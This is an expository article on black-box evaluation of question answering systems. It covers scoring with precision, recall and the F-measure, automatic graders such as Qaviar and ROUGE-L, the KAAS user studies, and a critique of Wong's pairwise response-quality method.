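# Black-box evaluation of question answering systems: scoring completeness, accuracy and relevance

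## What does it mean to judge a question answering system as a black box?

A question answering system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. The early ones were front ends to databases, such as LUNAR, which let geologists ask about the chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1977) lists requests that LUNAR could handle, such as "What is the average concentration of olivine in breccias?" From 1999 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises, had systems find short answers in close to a million articles. Today's chatbots accept questions on almost anything and produce answers of any length. Little inside a chatbot resembles LUNAR,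 which translated each question into a small procedure and ran it on a database, but seen from the outside, both take a question and return an answer.

In black-box evaluation, the evaluator asks a system questions and marks the answers it returns, without looking at how the system produced them. Glass-box evaluation examines the system's components and the intermediate results that pass between them.

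Black-box evaluation concerns "what a system does", while glass-box evaluation concerns how it does it. These usual definitions appear in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (Palmer and Finin, 1990), the published account of a meeting on how to measure progress in the field. Language researchers were using both terms by September 1988, when Finin (1988) invited participants to that meeting in *Workshop on Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*. "Black box" was in use slightly earlier than "glass box". *Evaluation of natural language processing systems*, a 1986 article from the Polytechnic of Milan, paired it with a "model-based" approach instead. By 1995, the distinction was in an introductory textbook, Allen's *Natural Language Understanding*.

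### One wrong answer, from outside and from inside

Suppose someone asks "What year was Martin Luther King murdered?" and the system returns 1964, the year King won the Nobel Peace Prize, instead of 1968. A black-box evaluator marks the answer wrong without investigating why the system returned it.

A glass-box evaluator also examines the output of each component inside the system, in order. Many TREC-era systems were pipelines, and *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation of question answering systems* (El Ayari, Grau and Ligozat, 2010) describes their usual stages. Question analysis determines the type of answer to look for, here a year, and picks a "focus", the entity or event the question is about. Passage selection fetches sentences that contain the focus and other terms from the question. Answer extraction takes a year from one of those sentences. The evaluator might find that question analysis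 picked "Martin Luther King" as the focus and dropped the murder, that passage selection then ranked a sentence about the Nobel Prize highly, and that extraction took 1964 from it. In that case, the error began in question analysis, although the wrong year appeared only at the end. To test this diagnosis, the evaluator corrects the focus by hand, reruns the later components and checks whether the answer is now 1968.

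The wrong year is an invented example of a real weakness. The system that El Ayari and colleagues were developing always chose a noun phrase as the focus, even when the question was about an event. They built a tool, REVISE, that stores intermediate results in a database where a developer can inspect and correct them. They used it to correct the focus of 36 questions about events and examined 587 sentences that contained both a correct answer and the corrected focus. On average, the answer was four words from the new focus, compared with eight words under the old definition. A developer can act on this finding, but could not have obtained it by only counting right and wrong answers.

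Woods reports that the LUNAR system answered 78% of the questions correctly at a demonstration in 1971. An outside observer would have known only that 22% failed. The builders also knew that 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in coding the dictionary, and only 10% because of serious trouble in parsing or interpreting the question. Clerical errors take minutes to fix, but getting a parser to handle a new construction may take months.

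### What each kind of evaluation can show

A system can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Boisen and Bates concede in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (1992) that their own black-box method may credit such answers. The problem is worst for yes-or-no questions, because random guessing gets about half of them right. Larger and more varied test sets reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

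The score also depends on who chose the questions. Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, found that the 78% from the LUNAR demonstration was based on 111 requests. The organisers had screened out comparisons and anything beyond the scope of the database, and an assigned typist, not the geologists, had entered the rest. *What Makes Evaluation Hard?* (Tennant, 1981) shows how a success rate can mislead. A user who wants an aircraft's down time for each month of a year can ask twelve easy questions or one harder one. Asking twelve raises the success rate far more but returns the same information. In tests of PLANES, a query system for aircraft maintenance records, the users whose questions succeeded most often solved fewer of their problems, because they spent their time on easy, repetitive queries.

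A developer may learn very little from a black-box score early in a project. In Allen's example, one system is right 50% of the time and a rival 40%, but the developer cannot tell from this which approach has more room to improve. Palmer and Finin add that black-box measurement is impossible until the whole application exists. A score for the whole system also combines many factors. A 1989 contest in extracting information from messages showed that a system covering 60% of the relevant language phenomena robustly could outscore one that covered 80% only under ideal conditions. Palmer and Finin thought this appropriate for a test of finished products, since end users care about the answer, not how the system reached it.

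Glass-box evaluation, by contrast, can locate a fault and measure how well a single part works, but it requires access to the system, which often only the builder has. It also requires agreement on what the parts are and what each should produce. In the 1980s there was no such agreement about how to represent meaning. According to Palmer and Finin, there were as many representations of a sentence as there were systems. Improving a component doesn't guarantee better answers either. El Ayari and colleagues warn that a new rule for handling synonyms can introduce noise and reduce the number of correct answers, so even a developer with full access has to check the final output.

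Systems of different design have to be compared as black boxes. Boisen and Bates point out that one system may have no level of representation that corresponds to another's, so there is nothing inside the two to compare. Their answers, however, can be put into a common format. The argument is stronger still for commercial chatbots, because their owners seldom let outsiders inspect them.

Whether a test is black-box or glass-box depends on which system is being evaluated. Feeding sentences to a parser and checking its output is a black-box test of the parser, but it provides glass-box information about the question answering system that contains the parser.

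### Reference answers, precision and recall

An evaluator marks a system's answer against a reference answer, which is prepared in advance. Writing one takes many decisions. Boisen and Bates worked on a series of US government tests in which systems answered questions about airline flights. Before the participants could score anything, they had to agree on some 60 principles of interpretation to settle matters such as whether a flight that serves a snack serves a meal. They also gave each question two reference answers, a minimum and a maximum. For a question about a flight's arrival time, the minimum answer contained the flight's identifier and the arrival time. The maximum answer also allowed the airline's name and the flight number. An answer had to contain everything in the minimum and nothing outside the maximum, so one that added the meal service was wrong. Without the upper limit,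 a system could return the same long row of flight data for three different questions and be marked correct on all of them.

Marking answers only as right or wrong doesn't show how much of a partly right answer is correct. Two measures from information retrieval, the study of document search, do. *Recall* is the share of the reference answer that the system's answer contains. *Precision* is the share of the system's answer that matches the reference answer. For example, TREC once asked for four US cities that have a Shubert theater. If a system returns five cities and three are right, its recall is 3/4 because it found three of the four cities, and its precision is 3/5 because three of the five it returned were right.

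Either measure is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A list of every US city has perfect recall, and a single safe guess can have perfect precision. The *F-measure* combines the two into one number. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall, the formula is

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The weight β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. The two count equally at β = 1, recall counts more above 1, and precision counts more below 1. Because the formula squares β, a value of 3 gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The table uses three values of β to score the answer above and a more cautious one that names only two cities, both correct.

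| Answer | Precision | Recall | F at β = 0.5 | F at β = 1 | F at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cities, both right | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Five cities, three right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The two answers tie at β = 1, and either can score higher under another weight. The correct weight depends on whether a missing city or a wrong one does more harm to the person asking, which cannot be determined from the answers.

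Recall is a natural measure of completeness when completeness means how much of a good answer is present. Tennant (1979) had earlier used "completeness" differently. *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers* defined "conceptual" and "linguistic" completeness as measurements of a system's coverage, meaning the range of ideas it can deal with and the range of phrasings it can accept. A system with broad coverage could still leave half the facts out of each answer. Tennant's later thesis proposed finding out what users expected of such a system by having a researcher play its part at the other end of a terminal and recording what people asked.

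### Comparing two rankings

Evaluators often care more about how systems rank than about their scores. *Kendall's tau* measures how closely the rankings produced by two marking methods agree. A pair of systems is concordant if both rankings put the same system ahead, and discordant if they disagree. To calculate tau, an evaluator counts both kinds of pair, subtracts the discordant count from the concordant count, and divides the result by the number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for *n* systems.

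If one method ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C, the two rankings order five of the six pairs the same way and differ only on C and D. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It ranges from −1 for fully reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

### Marking short answers by hand and by program

Factoid questions, which ask for a short fact such as a name, date or number, are the easiest to mark, but marking them still requires care. Teufel (2007), in *An Overview of Evaluation Methods in TREC Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, describes the procedure at TREC. Each system returns an answer together with a document that should support it. Two assessors independently mark the answer correct, unsupported or incorrect, and an adjudicator decides where they differ. "Unsupported" means that the answer is right but the document does not show it. Answers are judged against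 the document collection, so a false answer counts as correct if one article in the collection supports it. One system named the actual governor of Texas and got no credit, because the collection was old and supported only the governor of the late 1980s.

All this reading takes a long time. At the 2001 contest, assessors had to judge an average of 309 pairs of answers and documents for each question. A developer who changes a system every day cannot wait for that. *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, by Breck, Burger and colleagues (2000), described a program called Qaviar that marked answers automatically by matching words. Model judges, which are language models that grade answers, now do the same job.

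Qaviar compares an answer with a human-written key. It drops common words such as "the" and reduces the remaining words to their stems, then computes recall, the fraction of the key's stems that appear in the answer. For the question "Who coined the term El Niño?", the key "Peruvian fishermen" becomes "peru" and "fisherman". The response "Fisherman: They called it El Niño" contains one of these two stems, so its recall is 1/2. Qaviar marks an answer correct if recall exceeds a preset threshold. It ignores precision, which Breck and colleagues justified by pointing to TREC's limit of 250 bytes per answer, or 50 in the stricter version of the task.

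Depending on the threshold, Qaviar's judgments matched the human assessors' on 93% to 95% of 37,927 responses to 198 questions from the 1999 contest.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the assessors had marked 32,159 of the responses wrong, and a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 85% of the time. (Breck and colleagues give this baseline as 78%, which does not fit their counts.) With the threshold at a recall of 0.25, Qaviar accepted 7,521 responses, of which the assessors had marked 2,125 (28%) wrong. Accepting only responses with full recall would have cut that share to 11%, but Qaviar would then have rejected 22% of the correct answers.

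Qaviar did better at ranking systems. Its ranking of the contest's 41 entries had a tau of 0.920 with the official ranking, which used three assessors per question. Rankings based on a single human assessor had an average tau of 0.956 with the official ranking. Ignoring ties, this means that Qaviar put about 33 of the 820 pairs of entries in the wrong order, and a single assessor about 18. A program can misjudge many individual answers and still rank systems well, as long as its mistakes affect all the systems about equally. They would not if one system padded its answers with likely words, because recall alone does not penalize extra words.

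The answer key was also not independent of the assessors, because its writer had consulted the contest's responses, including those the assessors had judged correct. Agreement might have been lower if the writer had not seen those responses. Breck and colleagues accepted this because they meant Qaviar for daily work at one site, not for picking winners.

Of 72 disagreements examined between Qaviar and the assessors, 7 were arguably the assessor's fault, 27 were hard to call, and 38 were Qaviar's mistakes, half of them over numbers. Programmers can make a scorer treat "10%" and "ten percent" as the same, but word order and negation are harder to handle. For example, "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" have identical recall because they contain the same words.

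Questions that ask why were even harder. TREC had asked why David Koresh, the leader of a besieged sect, wanted a typewriter from the FBI. One correct response contained the phrase "to record his revelations", and another contained "writing the revelations of the Twelfth Seal". The only important word these share is "revelations", and a third system might have written "chronicle" or "transcribe" and received no credit for it. Breck and colleagues left open whether any list of topics could serve as an answer key for a request such as the arguments for and against gun control. The proposal that Diekema, Yilmazel and Liddy made in 2004 concerned answers of that kind.

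## Why can some answers not be marked simply right or wrong?

In *Evaluation of Restricted Domain Question-Answering Systems*, Diekema, Yilmazel and Liddy (2004) explained why a TREC-style test did not suit the Knowledge Acquisition and Access System (KAAS), which they had built at Syracuse University. KAAS answered questions about reusable launch vehicles (spacecraft that can fly more than once) from aeronautical engineering students at two universities. It searched textbooks, technical papers and websites that the students' teachers had chosen. The researchers' group had taken part in three TREC contests, so they began with TREC's method, which needs short factual questions, an answer key and a collection of documents.

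Evaluators of general systems could take questions from the logs of public search services, but nobody had such logs for launch vehicles. The researchers evaluating KAAS hired two second-year students, who read old class papers and wrote questions such as "What is APAS?" The students did not know enough to judge the answers, so a doctoral student had to help. When KAAS found nothing, it wasn't always clear whether it had missed the answer or the collection did not contain one, which made recall hard to measure. Complex answers did not fit the simple text patterns that TREC used for automatic marking. The researchers also had to convert most of the documents to plain text, which took time.

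The contest also favoured a technique that KAAS could not use. Many TREC systems chose between candidate answers by checking which one appeared most often on the web near the question's keywords. A small technical collection seldom repeats an answer often enough for this method to work.

Real users asked harder questions than the hired students had written. No name, date or number can answer one user's question about how difficult it is to mould graphite-epoxies (carbon fibres set in resin) compared with the alloys or ceramics that might protect a spacecraft from heat.

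Diekema and colleagues wrote that the real questions "did not look anything like" the test questions. In an earlier paper, *What do You Mean?*, Diekema, Yilmazel and colleagues (2003) reported that TREC's questions all fitted the 14 types their software recognised, while the students' questions "defy this organization entirely". Their counts in *Finding Answers to Complex Questions*, where Diekema, Yilmazel and colleagues sorted 342 of the students' questions by type, show more overlap. Of these, 80 were simple factoid questions, 41 asked for a quantity such as a temperature, and 34 asked for a definition. "What is a liquid metal?" has the same form as "What is APAS?" Together these types made up 45% of the questions. Another 64 were "how" and "why" questions that needed an explanation, including the one about graphite-epoxies. A factoid test would therefore have covered a good part of what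 the students asked but missed the questions that were hardest to mark.

### What the students wanted from an answer

The TREC method also left out the users, so the researchers turned to two surveys of students who had used KAAS. Each survey was part of a larger course evaluation with 25 to 30 students, who commented on the system in their own words. Three researchers independently analysed the comments and listed what seemed to matter, then agreed on five areas after discussion.

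*System performance* meant speed and availability. One student gave up because an answer "took so long". *Database content* covered the quality, range, size and age of the documents. *Display* concerned how students entered questions and saw results, and some would have preferred to type keywords. *Expectations* mostly concerned Google, which all the students knew and which was faster. The remaining area, *answers*, had four parts: completeness, accuracy, relevance, and usefulness for the task at hand.

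Diekema and colleagues said that TREC already tested the first three of these in some form, but not usefulness for a task. They argued that an exact snippet is a poor answer for someone learning a subject, who also needs the surrounding text. Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003) had found something similar in *What Makes a Good Answer?*, an experiment with 32 students. Their mock system answered every question correctly, so a right-or-wrong mark would have been the same whether the answer came with no source text, one sentence, a paragraph or the whole document. The students liked the paragraph best and the bare answer least. When they had several related questions to answer, they typed fewer than half as many queries with whole documents as with bare answers, although they did not finish significantly faster.

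The KAAS surveys are weak evidence. The researchers no longer had the forms and did not know how many students had completed the part about KAAS, though they believed most had. They quoted parts of comments without counting how many students had made each point, so readers cannot tell how many students cared about completeness.

Diekema and colleagues wrote that explanations, summaries, biographies and comparative evaluations "cannot be meaningfully rated as simply right or wrong" and need finer scores. They made this claim in a single sentence and gave no argument for it. It did not come from the surveys either, and none of the comments they quoted concerns marking. The claim is plausible, but it still needs a defence.

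### Four reasons an answer resists a single mark

An answer can be partly true. A reply to the graphite-epoxy question might describe the resin and the alloys correctly but make a false statement about ceramics. Marking it right would ignore the false statement, and marking it wrong would give it the same score as an entirely false answer.

An answer can also be true but incomplete, for example if it compares graphite-epoxies with alloys but never mentions ceramics. The KAAS team had this problem with a question that looked like a factoid: "At what temperatures do liquid metals typically exist?" Spread over several paragraphs, one document in their collection gave the melting point of mercury and an upper limit for the alkali metals, but no figure for metals made of heavier elements. A student who read it would have learned a lot but not found the full answer.

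Some questions have several good answers. If asked to compare materials, one engineer might consider the equipment needed to shape them, and another might consider how often the parts crack. This is mainly a problem for the answer key, because different answers can still all be right. For example, "Paris, Rome, Madrid" and "Oslo, Vienna, Prague" are both right if someone asks for three cities in Europe. Explanations are harder to mark because two acceptable answers may also differ in quality, and marking both as right would not show that one is better.

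Finally, an answer may be good only for some readers. In the Kansas Press Association's *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot's answer* (2026), the university librarian Leo Lo gives the example of asking Google whether to take a daily aspirin. US medical guidance is to weigh the benefit to the heart against the risk of bleeding for each person, so "yes" may be sound advice for one reader and dangerous for another. Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. A KAAS user who asked how the shuttle flies might have meant its launch, its orbit, its navigation or the fact that it flies upside down, and a correct answer about one of these would not help a student who meant another.

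### Can the answer be split into parts that are right or wrong?

The best defence of right-or-wrong marks is that they can be applied to parts of an answer. If an answer makes ten statements and nine are true, an assessor can mark each statement and report 9/10. The assessor can also list the points that a good answer needs and mark each one present or absent. The list of cities with a Shubert theater was scored in this way, using precision and recall. Later methods split longer texts into claims to measure accuracy, or into "nuggets" of information to measure completeness.

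Right-or-wrong decisions can also be more consistent. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran four language-model graders twice on up to 427 short factual answers. The graders repeated their correct-or-incorrect decisions far more reliably than in-between ones such as "partial". A separate test compared model judges with human labels on 384 answers. A judge limited to right or wrong had a slightly lower average error than one with a five-point scale (0.112 against 0.116), but the five-point judge was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (0.930 against 0.894, where 1 is perfect).

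This test could not show much benefit from finer marks, because the questions asked for short facts and the human labels were only "correct" or "incorrect". Feng and colleagues' grader, which combines the two approaches, was the most accurate one tested, with an error of 0.077. A model fills in a form of mostly fixed choices, and a program turns the choices into a score between 0 and 1. The grader also had access to retrieved evidence, which the other judges lacked, so the form alone does not explain its lead.

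Splitting works well for answers that are partly true or partly complete, but comparisons are harder. One KAAS user asked what advantages and disadvantages an aluminium alloy has over a titanium alloy as the core of a honeycomb panel. The researchers expected the system to return, at best, one passage about each metal, leaving the comparison to the student or a later stage of processing. Every statement in both passages might be true and relevant, yet neither passage would explain which metal is better or why. An evaluator can add "compares the two metals" to the list of required points, but somebody still has to judge how good the comparison is, and that cannot be marked simply right or wrong either.

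If each part of an answer is scored separately, a system can also score well by repeating one true sentence or stopping after it. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, suggested scoring long answers sentence by sentence, but warned that the method would need penalties for repetition and for very short answers.

An evaluator who has marked every part of an answer still has to decide what the marks mean for the whole. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about checking individual facts, and proposes sorting whole answers into eight ranked classes instead. Three classes share the top rank: answers that match the reference exactly, answers that express the same meaning in other words, and answers that are different but equally correct. The other five, from best to worst, are correct answers with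 true additions, partial answers, correct answers with false additions, answers with other mistakes, and answers that contradict the reference or the question.

Suppose again that someone asks for three European cities. "Paris and Rome" is a partial answer, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo" is a correct answer with a false addition, with a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1. Each city can be marked right or wrong, but which answer ranks higher depends on how much a missing city counts against a wrong one. Yotkova and colleagues rank the partial answer higher. Under the F-measure, the partial answer scores lower at β = 1 (0.80 to 0.86) and higher at β = 0.5 (0.91 to 0.79).

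People can apply such classes fairly consistently, at least to short answers. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 of the examples that Yotkova and colleagues had produced with the help of a language model. Their labels agreed with the originals at a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, answers made to illustrate a class are probably easier to classify than natural ones.

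Splitting helps least with answers that suit only some readers. The facts about aspirin and bleeding are the same for everyone but matter more to some readers than to others. An evaluator can deal with this only by specifying the reader in advance. Diekema and colleagues suggested something similar, that test questions could come with a description of the user's task, which would determine how long and detailed a good answer should be.

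Their claim therefore holds for whole answers, but it is too strong if it means that marking an explanation never involves right-or-wrong decisions. Many of the smaller decisions can be right-or-wrong, but choosing the parts, weighing them and judging how well they fit together still requires a finer scale.

### Why counting shared words failed

For years researchers could give long answers a graded score more easily by counting the words they shared with human answers, much as Qaviar did with short ones. One popular measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and computes precision and recall from its length. This method doesn't require anyone to decide what the parts of an answer are or whether they are true.

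Krishna and colleagues tested ROUGE-L on ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A typical question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. They built a system that topped a public leaderboard for the dataset, then compared it with clearly unacceptable answers. The table gives scores out of 100 on the dataset's validation questions. RAG and BART + DPR were existing systems that looked up documents before writing an answer.

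| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Human answer to a different question, chosen at random | 16.2 |
| RAG | 16.1 |

Repeating the question, which tells the reader nothing, scored higher than both existing systems. The new system scored higher than the human answers. But volunteers who compared the two without knowing which was which preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time; the rest were ties. They said both answers were often fluent, but one would eventually wander off topic.

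Length explains part of the result. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to a tenth of their length, the score fell from 24.4 to 17.4, so longer answers had an advantage regardless of quality. Repeating the question scores well because a good answer usually mentions the things the question asks about. Good answers also share few words. ELI5 has about 12 human answers per question, many of them to open questions such as "What causes traffic?", and even the longest one overlapped only modestly with the rest. In one case, a human answer about shielding electronics scored 18.6, while a random answer about "fast lanes" scored 19.4.

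The systems in this test are far weaker than current chatbots, but the measure would still fail to distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones if the systems were better. The volunteers also found the answers hard to judge. Most of them were computer science students who did not know the topics well, and they needed about two minutes for each pair of answers. They found the task especially hard when part of an answer was correct and the rest was repetitive or contradictory.

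### Which qualities go with usefulness?

The KAAS surveys recorded which qualities students mentioned, but not how much each one mattered. In *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering*, Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this with 12 participants. Each participant supplied 28 questions, most from their own search history. Four were factoid, and the other 24 covered how-to, cause and effect, description, comparison, advice and debate. Each question received one answer from another participant and one from Google. The person who had asked the question then rated each answer's usefulness on a five-point scale and how far it had each of 12 qualities.

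The table gives the rank correlation between usefulness and each of some of these qualities. A correlation of 1 means that the two ratings always rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Quality | Non-factoid questions | Factoid questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: is about the subject of the question | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Completeness: covers every aspect of the question | 0.65 | 0.52 |
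| Comprehensiveness: gives detailed information | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Correctness: contains an accurate response | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Brevity: has nothing redundant | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Referencing: points to further sources | 0.08 | −0.01 |

For non-factoid questions, completeness, accuracy and relevance, the three qualities Diekema and colleagues named in 2004, all came near the top, but too close together to rank. Askers who found an answer useless were more likely to rate it incomplete or short of detail than irrelevant or incorrect, so marking only correctness would have missed a common complaint. Detail mattered much less for factoid questions, which a phrase can often answer. Word overlap again did poorly on non-factoid answers, where ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.34 with usefulness. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, reached 0.42.

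The participants who wrote answers also predicted how useful those answers would be. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the askers' ratings, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Although they had read the question and tried to help, they could not tell what the asker would value. An assessor who marks answers to other people's questions may have the same difficulty.

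Twelve people are a small sample, and each rated both the usefulness of an answer and its qualities. An asker who liked an answer may have rated it highly on everything. Ratings for completeness and relevance correlated with each other at 0.67, slightly more than either did with usefulness, so the askers may not have judged completeness and relevance separately.

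## What did the early proposals leave unspecified, and how was the gap first filled?

Diekema and colleagues asked evaluators to measure completeness, accuracy and relevance, but did not say how. A year later, a Malaysian master's thesis, *Practical Approach to Knowledge-Based Question Answering with Natural Language Understanding* (Wong, 2005), discussed three proposals for black-box evaluation: Allen's 1995 textbook, a 2002 paper by Nyberg and Mitamura, and the paper by Diekema and colleagues. Wong thought the approach comprehensive, but wrote that "none of the authors provide further details on the formal measures" for scoring and ranking systems.

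Diekema and colleagues named possible metrics for answers but did not explain how to calculate them. They did explain how to calculate a system's up-time, as the share of a period during which it was available. They also suggested measuring the authority of a document collection by the share of it that core researchers in the field had written.

Nyberg and Mitamura's paper, *Evaluating QA Systems on Multiple Dimensions*, comes from a workshop in Las Palmas in May 2002. Diekema and colleagues cite it for two further criteria, usefulness and speed. *Dr. Tux* (2018), a paper about a question answering system for Ubuntu users, credits Nyberg and colleagues with "several criteria". Neither paper mentions a formula, which fits Wong's complaint but does not prove it. The workshop's participants thought that evaluation needed more work. Maybury published their plan for the field in *Toward a Question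 Answering Roadmap*, and it lists the need for evaluation methods among the roadblocks.

Formal scoring existed elsewhere. *Cooperation between black box and glass box approaches* (2002) describes TREC's contest as a black-box test in which each system returned five ranked answers per question and received a score for their correctness. By 2003, TREC also had a formula for scoring definition questions, whose answers can be partly complete.

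Wong knew that TREC used the F-measure but rejected it for three reasons. It needs a large collection of documents, whereas some systems answer from a knowledge base. It treats every answer as either correct or incorrect. Its results also depend on the collection, so they do not carry over from one subject to another.

The first two reasons are weak. Precision and recall for the Shubert theater question did not depend on where the system found the cities, and both were fractions. Wong doubted that anyone could count pieces of knowledge the way they count documents and say that two out of three answer the question, but later methods that count nuggets do something very similar. The third reason is sound, but it applies to any test with questions on one subject, including Wong's own.

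Older numerical measures did not score answers, so they did not help either. Wong describes one by Facemire (1989) that averaged the size of a system's vocabulary, the speed and accuracy of its parsing, and its "overall experience". Another, by Srivastava and Rajaraman (1995), rated a questioner who had to guess what a respondent was thinking of in as few questions as possible.

### What a formal method has to fix

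Two evaluators who agree that answers should be complete, accurate and relevant can still produce different rankings from the same answers. To prevent this, a method has to specify seven things in advance.

| Decision | Some possible choices |
|---|---|
| Unit judged | The whole answer, each sentence or each claim |
| Criteria | Completeness, accuracy, relevance or others, each with a definition |
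| Scale | Right or wrong, five levels, or a fraction |
| Judge | The person who asked, an expert, the developer or a program |
| Combination within an answer | An average of the criteria, or a minimum that the answer must reach on each |
| Average over questions | Equal weight for every question, or more for long or important ones |
| Ranking rule | Order by average score, or by the number of rivals beaten |

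*Dr. Tux* first scored answers as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0). The system then answered a question about an overheating laptop with advice for Acer laptops. *Dr. Tux* calls this answer partially correct because some of the advice might help with other makes, but the scale had no score for partially correct answers.

How an evaluator averages over questions can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a good answer to one question contains ten points and a good answer to another contains two. System A gives nine of the ten points and neither of the two. System B gives five of the ten and both of the two. If both questions count equally, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.75. If the evaluator pools all twelve points instead, A scores 9/12, or 0.75, and B scores 7/12, or 0.58.

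### Wong's method

Wong had built NaLURI, a system that turned technology news into a network of facts about legal cases and answered questions from it. To test it, Wong prepared 45 questions about such cases, such as "When did AT&T file its case against Microsoft?" Some were commands, such as "List the companies who sued Microsoft", and one was a true-or-false question. Wong compared NaLURI with two public online systems. AnswerBus searched the web and returned sentences that seemed to contain an answer. START, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered from stored knowledge.

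The evaluator first sorts each system's responses into categories. Every test includes two categories, best quality and lowest quality. The evaluator can add others, and Wong added one for responses given when a system has no answer and another for responses that point out a possible misspelling. The evaluator then describes each system's responses in each category.

| Category | AnswerBus | START | NaLURI |
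|---|---|---|---|
| Best quality | Partly meets the question's requirements | Accurate and direct | Accurate and direct |
| Lowest quality | Completely irrelevant | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| No answer | Uninformative | Uninformative | Informative |
| Suspected misspelling | Does not apply | Points it out | Points it out |

Next, the evaluator compares the systems two at a time, so three systems make three pairs. In each category, the system with the better description gets 1 point and the other gets 0. If the descriptions are equally good, both get 0. Each column of the table lists the points in the same order as it names the systems.

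| Category | AnswerBus v. NaLURI | START v. NaLURI | START v. AnswerBus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and lowest quality | 0–1 | 0–0 | 1–0 |
| No answer | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0 |
| Suspected misspelling | 0–1 | 0–0 | 1–0 |
| Total | 0–3 | 0–1 | 2–0 |

NaLURI's total is 3 + 1 = 4, START's is 0 + 2 = 2, and AnswerBus's is 0. The score does not include speed, which Wong measured separately over a dial-up connection. AnswerBus was the fastest, averaging 2.7 seconds, against 3.3 for START and 3.9 for NaLURI.

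The general template has separate rows for best and lowest quality, but Wong merged them in the score table without explaining why. Separate rows would probably have given NaLURI and START another point each against AnswerBus, the only system with irrelevant responses, but the ranking would have stayed the same. The rules do not say how to score a system when a category does not apply to it. AnswerBus lost two points for having no spelling hints, whereas having no irrelevant responses is a strength.

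Wong, Sahib and Goh (2005) presented the method at a conference that September in *Evaluation of response quality for heterogeneous question answering systems*. Goh, Ardil and colleagues, including Wong, reported it again in a later paper, *A black-box approach for response quality evaluation of conversational agent systems*, with a chatbot called AINI in place of NaLURI. This does not look like a second test, because the totals are again 4, 2 and 0, the three AINI responses they print are identical to NaLURI's, and they still code AINI as N.

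### Descriptions in place of answers

The score does not reflect how many responses fall into each category. Two systems that fit the same description tie on best quality, even if one answers 40 questions accurately and the other answers 5.

The actual test was even more lopsided. Wong printed every response in an appendix, and START answered none of the 45 questions. It replied "I don't know" to "Who sues Microsoft?", for example. NaLURI returned an answer, right or wrong, to at least 40. The two systems still tied on best quality, because Wong described START's best responses as accurate and direct. This is the only description of a system's responses for which Wong gives no example.

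The description may have been true of START in general, but nothing START returned in this test supports it. If START had received no credit for best quality, NaLURI would have gained a point against it, and AnswerBus would have received the point that went to START. The totals would then have been 5 for NaLURI and 1 each for START and AnswerBus.

NaLURI's answers needed checking too, and Wong describes no answer key. The example of an accurate and direct answer is NaLURI's reply to a question about who presided over the end of a spamming case. It named Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, but attorneys general bring cases rather than preside over them. NaLURI also dated AT&T's suit against Microsoft to 2002, while a sentence AnswerBus found for another question gave the date as May 2001. Two of the people NaLURI listed as judges were John Wayne and Rob Lowe, which suggests that somebody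 had entered film actors' names as test data.

The score did not measure completeness. When asked who sues Microsoft, NaLURI named RealNetworks and AT&T, while AnswerBus returned six headlines about people and companies suing Microsoft, including Sun, RealNetworks, Netscape and Novell. AnswerBus gave the more complete answer for a user interested in cases beyond NaLURI's collection. NaLURI still got the point for quality because the method compares one general description of each system.

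NaLURI may still have deserved first place. START answered nothing, and AnswerBus often did very badly. When Wong asked who had won a case between the telephone companies Vonage and AT&T, AnswerBus returned a customer's complaint about Vonage's service. But a plain count of right answers could have shown NaLURI's lead and its size. Wong described the questions as all factual, so an assessor could mark most answers right or wrong. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the method would handle explanations or comparisons, which were the reason for wanting a new method.

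### What a point is worth

Every category carries the same weight, so pointing out a misspelling earns as much as answering accurately. START suggested ten times that a word might be misspelled, but nine of these hints were false alarms (five about "Vonage", three about "sided" and one about "spamming"). Only "caset", for "case", was a real mistake. START still tied with NaLURI in this category and beat AnswerBus. Its two points in the whole test came from this category and from accuracy, although it gave no accurate answers.

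NaLURI's lead over START came entirely from the "no answer" category, where it won a point against each rival for explaining its failures. Such explanations can help by correcting a mistake in the question. Wong asked, for example, when Excite had filed its case against Microsoft, and NaLURI replied that there was no filing with Excite as plaintiff. According to its other answers, Microsoft had sued Excite.

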